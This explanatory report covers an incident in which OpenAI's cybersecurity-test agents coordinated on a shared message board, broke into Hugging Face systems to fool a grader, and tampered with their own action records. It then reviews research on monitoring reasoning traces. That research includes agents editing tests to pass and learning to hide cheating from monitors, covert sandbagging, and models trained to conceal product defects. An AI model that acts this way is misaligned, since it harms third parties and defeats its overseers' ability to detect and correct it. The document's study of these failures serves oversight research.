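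Technical resets sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent activity from its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its trace that it had found messages it had sent but could not remember sending. A monitor with only that agent's transcript would not have seen the erased activity either.

The agents also had trouble telling who had written what. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, some began digitally signing important messages. At least 19 agents posted the public keys needed to check signatures, but the investigators found a case where an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

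### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it. On 11 July, hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs. They broke into parts of the company's production systems and took private data.

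The investigators had AI analysts search the traces of 100 agents for their motives for joining the attack. These agents had all joined during the hour when recruitment peaked, and an agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive found in the trace | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
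| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts judged that about 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the grader, and about 30% by solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, because another agent's record might contain a solution and also show how the grader had judged it. A trace also contains only the reasons the agent wrote down. Here, though, the agents' behaviour supports the stated motive, since they kept searching after they had the flags.

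Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she at first thought the agents were trying to steal answer keys. OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. A log of the agents' actions could support either account, because it would show them breaking in and taking data in both cases.

The traces also showed that agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then continued because the task was impossible and it saw "peers doing it". Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. At least one agent declined, calling the activity malicious. Agents sometimes used the board to restrain each other as well as to recruit. When another agent asked there whether it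 could email the owner of a private dataset, a fellow agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Their written reasoning showed this motive, but a monitor with access only to their scores would have recorded ordinary failures. Agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Small tests of this succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts, so the investigators could not rule out that they had missed something subtler. A separate search found no evidence that agents planned to manipulate their written reasoning to fool the grader.

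### What the investigators needed the traces for

The investigators could not explain the incident from the messages alone. The messages were in compressed English, full of abbreviations and invented names, and were hard to understand without knowing what the writer and reader had been doing. For example, "PHASEONE" was part of the names of the board's founder and the newcomer that took over its work, but the investigators thought for a while that it referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. Other agents often understood the messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

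The investigators learned this only on their third visit, when OpenAI gave them a nearly complete set of transcripts. They had received the full copy of the board more than two weeks earlier, at the end of their first visit. With the fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, read the reasoning around it, sort messages into projects and work out the order of events. On that visit they discovered the newcomer's role, the overall structure of the projects and the successful tampering. The extra time must also have helped, and they did not measure how much they would have learned from the commands and messages without the reasoning.

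A partial set of traces is much less useful than its size suggests, because following an instruction from agent to agent requires a record of each one. If the set contains a fraction $c$ of the relevant activity, and gaps occur at random, the chance of having every link in a chain of $k$ agents is

$$P(\text{complete chain})=c^k.$$

The transcripts available on the second visit covered roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. At that coverage, the chance of having all the links in a chain of three agents is about 3%. The final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board, which raises the chance to about 73%. The real gaps weren't random, so these figures are only illustrative.

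Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, considered it a mitigating factor that the agents used natural language for both messages and reasoning, but said this probably won't be true in future. He thought the reasoning traces gave the team a fairly good overall picture of why agents helped one another, whether they knew their behaviour was unwanted, and what deception they engaged in. If agents reasoned in internal numbers instead, investigators could still see their commands but would have to guess at their motives, awareness and deception.

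### Nobody watching, or nobody able to follow

The agents coordinated through language, which people could read once they looked. OpenAI had several opportunities to look earlier. Agents left their first deliberate note in the store on 12 May, asking for a missing file. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an early message board. On 27 June, security staff linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using another such board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

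A surge of activity then crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, wiped the messages and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not yet understand the board's significance, and another board appeared a day later. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. On 20 July, OpenAI found out that its own agents were involved, a day after a security tool had flagged unusual account activity.

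The incident was mainly a failure to watch the agents and to act on what people had seen. The agents wrote openly about cheating in their traces. OpenAI later tested its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky commands before they run in some of its products, on transcripts from the incident. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose what to test after it knew what had happened.

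Watching only the main board would have missed other channels. Another board had opened five hours earlier in a different part of the same store, and agents also exchanged files on outside websites. When OpenAI shut the channels down, its staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would come to roughly a billion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day more than 20 years. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits.

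These AI analysts missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board, who were fellow attackers, had approved the submission. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators noticed no lying, but they weren't confident that they would have detected it.

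Greenblatt concluded that researchers have no good way to oversee large groups of agents, and that the problem is growing faster than better AI helps to solve it. His experience supports the first claim more strongly than the second, because the second is about a trend and he investigated only one case. Hiring people to watch, and giving them authority to stop a run, would address the failures of May and June. But to follow a thousand agents at once, those people would also need automatic records of who wrote and read each message, and AI analysts that don't take the agents' side.

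Outsiders have less evidence than the investigators had. OpenAI limited the investigators' public report to thirty verbatim excerpts from reasoning traces, so many of the others appear only as paraphrases.

### How such communication develops

The team found agents exchanging messages in something like a public forum. Before the investigation, Cotra had seen reports of agents "leaving notes" and thought they might be a garbled reference to automatic summaries of an agent's history. OpenAI's review of its training runs suggests how such a forum can develop. Agents first wrote notes into shared storage as external memory or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they weren't alone and began to reply.

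OpenAI had AI systems search the traces from one training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit spread from training with an official collaboration tool, where it is useful to help other agents. The explanation is plausible, but the review only describes what happened. Testing it properly would require training a similar model without the tool and comparing the two.

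Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. Longer reasoning may have made them more willing to break rules, or may only have given them more time to find the board. Researchers could measure how much the messages contributed to cheating by running the same agents on the same impossible tasks, with and without a store they could write to. To test the effect of summaries, they could give some copies of an agent the full history and others a summary of it, then compare their behavior. Researchers can't answer either question from the July records, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability and didn't vary these conditions.

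The July figures also don't indicate how often customers' agents behave this way, because OpenAI ran the agents behind those figures without the safeguards in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the software and standing instructions from one of those products cut the rate at which agents attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. The experiments don't show whether agents would also stop leaving each other messages.

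### Where reasoning ends and communication begins

OpenAI's policy of rewarding what a model does and leaving its reasoning alone requires a clear line between the two. The line was obvious with o1-preview, which reasoned and then answered. An agent may now reason for a paragraph, run a command, read the result, ask another agent for help and go back to reasoning. Pachocki warned that this kind of mixing makes the line harder to keep. A message can leak private data, mislead a customer or recruit another agent into an attack, so a developer can't leave messages alone as it does reasoning.

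But messages also contain reasoning. Suppose an agent decides in its trace that it can't pass a test honestly, then asks the other agents, "Has anyone found a way around test 14?" The trace is off limits to training, but the question is an action that a developer would want to discourage. If the agent instead sends the others its whole line of thought, a grader that scores the message also scores the reasoning. Training might then teach the agent to stop looking for ways to cheat. It might also teach the agent to ask in vaguer terms and leave out the explanation. That would make the message less informative, and possibly the trace too, since the same network writes both.

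Much of the text on the July board falls into this area. Using rough text patterns, the investigators counted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas and 19,000 that asked a question or made a request. Many of these served the same purpose as a line in a trace, such as proposing an explanation for a reset or listing what an agent had already ruled out. A monitor that read only the traces would have missed some of the group's thinking, and a developer that trained on every message would have put training pressure on that thinking.

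Private notes are also hard to classify, because a note becomes a message if another agent finds it, as happened with some of the notes in OpenAI's store. A developer could supervise everything that reaches someone else and leave alone any file that only its author can read. That would protect an agent's working notes in the same way as its trace, but only if agents can't read each other's private notes.

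## How training changes what the reasoning reveals

When a model writes in its trace that it plans to cheat, its developer can penalise the plan. Baker and colleagues tried this in the same study that measured how much a trace adds to a record of actions. The agent cheated less, but it also learned to cheat without mentioning it. Researchers have since found weaker versions of this effect in training that did not target the trace.

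### Penalising what a monitor finds

Baker and colleagues trained an agent to repair small code repositories and rewarded it when every test passed. They told it not to edit the tests but didn't prevent it from doing so. A run counted as cheating if the finished code passed the tests as the agent had left them but failed at least one of the original tests.

One version of the agent earned a reward whenever its code passed the tests. The other earned a reward only if its code passed the tests and GPT-4o, reading only the trace, did not flag the run. The first version cheated more and more openly, and the monitor caught nearly all of it. The second cheated less and wrote honest fixes more often, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical trace, the second version considered a few ways to fix the problem and some files to check, then edited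 a test so that it would pass.

The reward explains this result. Let $T$ be 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be 1 if the monitor flags the trace and 0 otherwise. The second version's reward was in effect

$$R=T(1-M).$$

Suppose an honest repair passes the tests 40% of the time and a cheat passes 95% of the time.

| What the agent does | Passes the tests | Monitor flags it | Average reward |
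|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repairs the code honestly | 40% | 2% | 0.39 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 95% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 95% | 2% | 0.93 |

An agent that has only ever cheated openly earns more reward by switching to honest repairs. But once it happens to cheat a few times without saying so in its reasoning, training reinforces those runs more than any others.

Cheating of this kind appeared later in training. Baker and colleagues compared training against a monitor with only using it to filter solutions. They let each version of the model try a problem up to 32 times, until the monitor accepted a solution. Early on, the penalised version produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised version and no more cheats. About a quarter of the way through training, the penalised version began to get far more cheats past the monitor, while the unpenalised version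 still rarely did. By the middle of training, though, the unpenalised version often produced nothing the monitor would accept in 32 tries.

The researchers could tell when the cheating stopped showing in the model's written reasoning only because they had set up tasks with a cheat that a program could detect. A developer who wanted to stop training before that point would need a similar check. Without one, the developer would see fewer alarms and more passed tests, and would probably conclude that the penalty had worked.

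The agent was not a frontier model, and editing a test takes little planning. A monitor that read its actions would have seen the edit. Baker and colleagues thought more complex cheats might be much harder to carry out without reasoning about them in the trace, though they expected models to get better at doing so.

The penalty on the trace led the agent to hide its cheating because cheating was an easy way to pass the tests and was penalized only when the agent wrote about it. Such a penalty doesn't have to cause hiding. If only honest repairs had passed the tests, the agent would have gained nothing by leaving cheating out of its trace.

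### Rewards that never touch the trace

Developers can try to avoid the problem by rewarding only a model's output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) reported that this can still make traces less revealing, in two ways. First, as described earlier, habits carry over from the output to the trace because the same network writes both. Second, what the model writes in its trace affects its output, so rewarding the output also shapes the trace.

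Suppose a developer penalises a customer service model whenever a reply mentions the customer's debts. Replies mention the debts 30% of the time when the trace discusses them, but only 5% of the time when it doesn't. If an acceptable reply scores 1 and any other scores 0, the average reward is 0.70 with traces that discuss the debts and 0.95 with traces that don't. Training therefore favours traces that leave out the debts, even though the grader never reads the traces. Pachocki's argument that outcome rewards give a model no direct incentive to hide anything still holds, but a monitor can now learn less from the trace about what the model knows.

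The study tested a remedy for each effect and got a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training does. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites work by Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which models trained with output rewards learned to hide their reasoning, and also hid it on tasks outside their training. A penalty meant for customer service could therefore affect how a model reasons about code.

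Rewards for short traces are another source of pressure, because tokens cost money. *Monitorability Is Trainable* measured the effect on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, by rewarding it for reaching correct answers with less reasoning. This reward gave the model no reason to keep reasoning steps that only a monitor needs. An AI judge rated how completely and clearly each trace explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. On hard science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps, a modest loss that left the traces mostly readable.

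Even using a monitor to find bugs in the training tasks could slightly change what the reasoning reveals. Suppose a set of tasks contains 100 bugs that an agent can exploit, and the agent writes openly about 90 of them. If developers fix every bug that the monitor reports, the agent will keep earning rewards only from the ten it exploits silently. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility because OpenAI had been fixing bugs in this way, but they had found no evidence of such an effect.

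### Grading traces by mistake

AI companies have also rewarded reasoning traces by accident. This can happen when a grader receives the whole run instead of only the model's answer, so anything in the trace can affect the score.

Anthropic disclosed such an error in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Graders could see the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes, and the error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was unsure how much this had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. Such training could explain why Claude models had more control over their traces than OpenAI's models did before Astra, but nobody has isolated the cause.

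OpenAI found similar mistakes in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of its Instant and mini models, though not GPT-5.5. OpenAI's analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added about deploying the affected models.

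Google published a clearer measurement of the harm in its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The company examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which rewards put direct pressure on the traces. Over the run, signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% less common. The share of cheats not mentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the traces were no longer visible, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

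The second run makes it likely that grading the traces, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the change. But there were only two runs, and a search for particular words would miss admissions worded differently. Most cheats still came with an admission at the end, unlike in Baker and colleagues' experiment, where the reward depended on the monitor's verdict in every run.

OpenAI's finding of no clear harm and Google's result can both be true, because the damage should depend on how many runs expose the trace to the grader and on how the grader uses it. A program that checks only whether the final number is correct ignores the trace, but an AI grader that looks for cheating may mark down the runs in which the model admits to it. A company that discovers it has exposed traces to its graders therefore needs to report how the graders used them as well as how many they received.

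### Does reinforcement learning give models more control?

In March 2026, OpenAI had reason to expect reinforcement learning to make models worse at controlling their traces, because the controllability score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open-weight model, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. In September, Korbak reported that Astra's controllability had increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with OpenAI's earlier models. In November, OpenAI concluded from its study of the model lifecycle that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability.

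These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training that rewards only correct mathematics doesn't reward following instructions about the wording of the trace, so the model may lose that ability. Reinforcement learning also tends to produce longer traces, which are harder to control. Frontier models now train on a much wider range of tasks, many of which mix reasoning with tools, messages and detailed instructions. Learning to follow instructions in those settings could carry over to the trace. Pachocki also wrote that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.

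Other evidence suggests that the choice of training data matters. Earlier work had found that monitorability improved early in reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, without anyone aiming for it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied this kind of training across several model families and subjects. They found that monitorability improved with some training data but not with other data, and that the diversity of the data was critical.

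Reinforcement learning can also give models more to hide. OpenAI studied o3 and newer models and found that training aimed at capabilities increased metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. The increase appeared in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests. This makes sense if thinking about the grader often helps a model earn a higher score. These thoughts help a monitor as long as the model writes them down. A model that has learned to think about its graders and can also control what it writes in its reasoning is more worrying than one with either trait alone.

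Astra's increase in controllability doesn't show that rewards taught it to control its trace to evade monitoring. Korbak also found that controllability correlates strongly with how capable models are without a chain of thought, across a few generations of OpenAI's models, so both may partly reflect greater general ability. To separate the causes, OpenAI could train some copies of one base model on mathematics alone and others on a broad mixture of tasks, then compare how well they control traces of equal length.

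### Model-written text as training data

The November finding about model-generated data involves one of the language feedback loops described earlier. Developers often train new models on reasoning that older ones wrote, usually after selecting the best examples. If those examples include traces that closely follow instructions, the new model can learn to do the same.

METR (2026) trained open-weight reasoning models on traces that followed one set of instructions, then measured the models' control over their traces with OpenAI's CoT-Control benchmark, which uses different instructions. In early results, the models became meaningfully better at following instructions in their traces. So training can raise the low scores that OpenAI found reassuring in March, at least for these models. A developer could weaken the protection that low control provides by using training data that looks harmless,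 such as neatly formatted reasoning from a model that does as users ask.

Writing by people can have a similar effect. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels trained models on made-up documents about monitoring, and the models began to disguise their reasoning. In one setting, documents taught a customer support model to conceal product defects. Further documents then described a monitor that reads traces and said the model would face shutdown if the monitor detected reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and no reward penalised the trace. Even so, the model kept denying defects and made its strategy harder to read.

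When *Monitorability Is Trainable* reproduced this setting with GPT-OSS-120B, the model explicitly denied a defect in 55.6% of the runs that had one, up from 0.7% before the training. A monitor reading the traces caught 39.5% of the denials. A description of how people would monitor the model evidently changed its behavior.

The public text that companies collect for pretraining now includes papers, system cards and news articles about monitoring. This material probably has a much weaker influence than the training in these experiments, which was concentrated and used a model that had already been taught to deceive customers. Developers could test this by removing such text from one model's training data and comparing its traces with those of an otherwise identical model.

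Removing suspicious text won't necessarily stop a trait from passing between models. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then trained another copy of the original model on the result. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the data never mentioned an animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning. Harmful tendencies also passed through filtered numbers and reasoning traces for mathematics problems.

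No code needs to be involved. The first model, the teacher, differs from the original by a small change to its parameters, $\Delta_T$. Training the second model, the student, to imitate the teacher's output changes its parameters by $\Delta_S$. Cloud and colleagues proved that, for a small enough training step from the same starting point,

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T\ge 0,$$

which means that the student never moves away from the teacher and generally moves towards it. Imitating the numbers can therefore bring along other effects of the same change, including the liking for owls.

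The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers didn't contain a message that any capable reader could decode. The experiment also doesn't show a model deliberately sending a message or passing on a detailed plan. The effect matters most when a company trains a model on text from another model with the same base, such as an earlier version. A trait can then pass to the new model even if the company checks the training data perfectly, so the company would also have to test the new model's behaviour.

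### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Most of these results support leaving traces alone. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), from researchers at Cambridge, Qualcomm and the University of Montreal, argues that developers should go further and add a training stage that makes traces more informative. The obvious method is to reward a model when a monitor judges its run correctly, but earlier attempts produced limited and inconsistent gains. This method also requires developers to decide in advance what the monitor should look for.

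The researchers instead reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. For a prompt $X$, trace $Z$ and output $O$, they try to increase the conditional mutual information $I(O;Z\mid X)$, which measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already seen the prompt. In practice, the model writes $n$ traces and outputs for the same prompt. The reward for trace $z_i$ and its output $o_i$ is

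$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\log\frac{P(o_i\mid x,z_i)}{\bar P_i},$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output and $\bar P_i$ is the average probability of that output across all $n$ traces.

Suppose a model writes four vague traces about solving a programming problem properly, and each time produces a program that just contains the expected test results. That program is equally likely after any of the four traces, so the reward is zero. Now suppose one trace describes a particular method, and a program using that method has a probability of 0.8 after that trace and 0.04 after each of the other three. The average probability across the four traces is 0.23, and the logarithm in the formula is $\log(0.8/0.23)$, or about 1.25. The trace gets a reward because it distinguishes this program from others the model might have written.

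A private code would also score well, because it would predict the output. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because a monitor may fail to extract it. The researchers therefore penalise the model if the same trace starts to lead to different outputs than before, which discourages it from giving words new meanings. They also focus the training on the least informative traces.

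They tested the method on three models whose traces earlier training had made worse. The first was the version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to write short traces. On the hard science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost score.

The second was a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor, and the third was the GPT-OSS-120B model that concealed product defects.

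| Model and measure | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Programming: solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programming: honest solutions that pass | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Programming: cheats that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Programming: other solutions that the monitor flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer support: defects that the model denies | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

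Uncaught cheats fell from about 85% to about 17% of all the programming solutions, and uncaught denials from about 34% to about 2% of the runs with a defect. Rewarding length alone raised the share of cheats caught on the programming tasks to only 3.9%, even though the traces were about as long as those from the new method.

Much of the improvement came from changes in behaviour. Before the training, the programming model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that worked only on the tests. Afterwards, it more often described a real solution and implemented it. This is welcome, but it is different from getting the model to disclose cheating it would have done anyway. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

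The penalty against new meanings helped in the programming test. Without it, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheats but also flagged 20.1% of the other solutions. The penalty did not help in the customer support test, where training without it eliminated the denials.

The method also helped models whose traces had not been deliberately degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor read part of a small DeepSeek model's trace and predicted whether the model's answer would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, while the traces became about 11% shorter. A model could have gained rewards just by copying its answer into the trace, but removing such copies hardly changed the monitoring results.

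Like the penalty in Baker and colleagues' experiment, this training puts direct pressure on the trace. But it doesn't involve a monitor, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor fails to detect. After accounting for length, the researchers also found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its traces on science questions.

There is a limit to what the reward can teach. A trace can't reduce uncertainty that doesn't exist, so

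$$I(O;Z\mid X)\le H(O\mid X),$$

where $H(O\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the output after reading the prompt. If a model always cheats in the same way on some task, an honest trace and an evasive one both earn nothing. The method works best when the model sometimes behaves differently, which gives training something to distinguish.

The researchers haven't yet shown that the gains persist after further training or when a model actively tries to evade monitoring. The largest model they tested was GPT-OSS-120B, and extending the method to long agent tasks would take a lot of compute because it requires sampling and scoring many alternative continuations. The method is also untested on a model like Astra, which can often do the relevant work without writing it down. The reward might get such a model to state its output in advance without revealing why it chose that output.

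## Whether to protect readable reasoning or replace it

Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all disclosed growing difficulty in monitoring their newest models. In response, some researchers want developers to protect written reasoning by not basing training rewards on it, limiting how much a network can compute between readable tokens, publishing monitorability results and keeping those results above a set minimum. Others, many of them interpretability researchers, expect readable reasoning to fail as a safeguard whatever developers do. Models write out their reasoning because it improves their performance, so if unreadable reasoning comes to work better, companies will probably choose it. These researchers would rather focus on reading models' internal states. Pachocki wants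 both, and much of the disagreement is about which should come first.

### What developers have promised

In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability. Pachocki and Greenblatt both signed it, and fourteen months later they took opposite sides over Astra.

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum recommended that companies avoid training traces to "look nice". It also recommended preferring architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until interpretability offers similar insight. A company might, for example, turn down a change that made its model slightly more capable but its trace much harder to read. Both recommendations apply only "all else equal", and the Forum said other considerations may override them. If the benefit were large enough, a company could therefore adopt a design that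 reasons without writing out its steps and still claim to have followed the advice.

OpenAI's commitments are more specific. It still aims to keep graders from seeing reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, despite the accidents it has disclosed, and its system card for Astra calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. The technology news site The Stack reported that OpenAI also promised to "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations.

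The statement doesn't specify the limit, but a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* indicates how close it might be. If future model generations bring similar declines, OpenAI expects to soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

An enforceable floor would need a fixed set of tests, a minimum score and a stated consequence for missing it. It would also have to apply to each kind of harm separately, because a model that scored 0.9 on nine tests and zero on a tenth would still average 0.81. Monitors that saw Astra's actions, for example, caught nearly all its sabotage but almost none of its covert sandbagging.

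### Why one company can't easily hold out

Companies can save money by giving up readable reasoning. Fortune reported that recurrent depth can considerably reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the cost of frontier models. The company keeps the savings, but everyone shares the added risk of an AI system that nobody can monitor.

Let $a$ be what a company gains by giving up readability while its rivals keep it, $b$ what it loses by keeping readability after its rivals have given it up, and $c$ the part of the added risk that the company bears itself. If

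$$a<c<b,$$

the company prefers to keep its models readable as long as its rivals do the same, but will give up if it thinks they have. Reliable information can then prevent a race. Pachocki's fear that "confused reporting" about Astra would start one makes sense in this situation, because a false belief about a rival would be enough.

If $a>c$, the company gains by giving up readability even when all its rivals keep it. Publishing results doesn't help much in that case unless the publicity itself hurts the company. Davies and Bearman hope it would, but they acknowledge Astra is a discouraging example. OpenAI reported the decline in monitorability, drew heavy criticism, including from US senator Chris Van Hollen, and released the model anyway.

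Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued for stronger measures in a September 2026 essay for Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute. According to Davies and Bearman's summary of the proposals, developers would commit to transparent architectures, or regulators would require them. A company that wanted to move away from written reasoning would first have to show that its models remained as easy to monitor. Some researchers would go further and ban recurrent designs.

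### What companies would have to disclose

Davies and Bearman propose five disclosures and checked how far the three leading developers already make them.

| Disclosure | What it would tell outsiders | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind so far |
|---|---|---|
| Access for qualified outsiders to raw traces and relevant details of the architecture | Whether the model still needs to write out complex reasoning | Partial at all three |
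| A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Whether people can still follow the trace | Partial at all three |
| Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | Whether the trace reflects the reasoning behind the answer | Partial at all three |
| The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitoring system | How well the whole system works | Partial at all three |
| Results with and without access to the trace | How much reading the trace adds | Full at all three |

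They take the audit as evidence that the whole set is feasible. That may be too optimistic, because four of the five rows contain only partial disclosures. Companies were typically marked partial because they tested a single area, published in a research paper instead of a system card, or provided summaries instead of raw data. They also use different tests and definitions, so outsiders can't easily compare their results.

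The list leaves out optimisation pressure on the trace, which may be the most important cause of the problem. Davies and Bearman scored 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria. Disclosing optimisation pressure got 5 for how informative it would be, but only 1 for how well outsiders could verify it. Its total of 12 was among the lowest, compared with 22 for access to raw traces. Under their scheme, outsiders might learn that a model's traces had become less faithful without learning whether the company had trained them to be.

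Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) focuses on model design and would have companies report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Including prototypes matters because a company can drop a design more easily before it has built a product on it.

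A company could state the depth as a multiple of the depth of a known open-weight model. An outside evaluator could check the figure without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. The figure would not reflect some dangers. For example, agents that shared their stored internal numbers could communicate in a form people can't read while adding little to the measured depth.

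Redwood also wants outside experts to review the evidence on monitorability regularly, for example every six months. They would see unredacted results and run their own tests of whether a model can evade its monitor. They would give the model increasing help, starting with a simple instruction, then an optimised prompt, and finally training. Some training is necessary because a model might otherwise hide its ability to evade the monitor.

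Redwood proposes that each company publish its own policy on which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show they are acceptable, and how it would trade performance against monitorability. It does not propose a maximum depth.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, worries that it is too early to talk about such auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Her objection is strongest against broad claims, such as the claim that a model's traces are faithful. Opaque serial depth is easier to audit because it can be calculated. Redwood's reviewers would also examine the experiments themselves, so they wouldn't have to wait for companies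 to agree on standard claims.

### What European law asks for

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. OpenAI has signed the whole code. According to TNW, the report covers evaluations, mitigations and the findings of external evaluators. It must also include five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. If the samples leave out the reasoning trace, officials can judge what the model did but not what a monitor reading the trace would have seen.

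The Stack noted that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in logging so that people can monitor risks. A provider might be able to meet that requirement with records of inputs, outputs and actions, even if the reasoning were unreadable.

Other rules depend on the amount of computing used in training. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that such thresholds leave out the computing done when a model is used. It lists the monitorability of reasoning traces among 20 mechanisms that could help fill the gap, but rates none of them as adequate against a highly capable, uncooperative state that runs the model itself.

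### Who can check a company's claims

Even a detailed disclosure is hard to trust if nobody outside the company can repeat the test. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite and the code for its main score. Outsiders can run these tests on open-weight models, whose full traces they can read. With most closed models, they get a summary or nothing. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* notes that they have few tools for checking whether a summary matches the trace.

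Companies have reasons to refuse access to raw traces. Competitors may train on them, and a trace may contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to embedded evaluators, accredited researchers, governments and independent verification bodies. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* would also include businesses that use AI in critical applications.

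Some companies already grant limited access. In a pilot assessment in early 2026, developers gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw traces when a specific safety question justifies it. Anthropic would generally seek to give evaluators architectural details that are highly relevant to risk, but warns that such information could easily leak.

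Access also has to come early enough to be useful. The UK AI Security Institute could not finish its tests of Astra as an agent before the system card appeared, which left it less certain how well Astra could evade monitors in practice.

### Reading internal states

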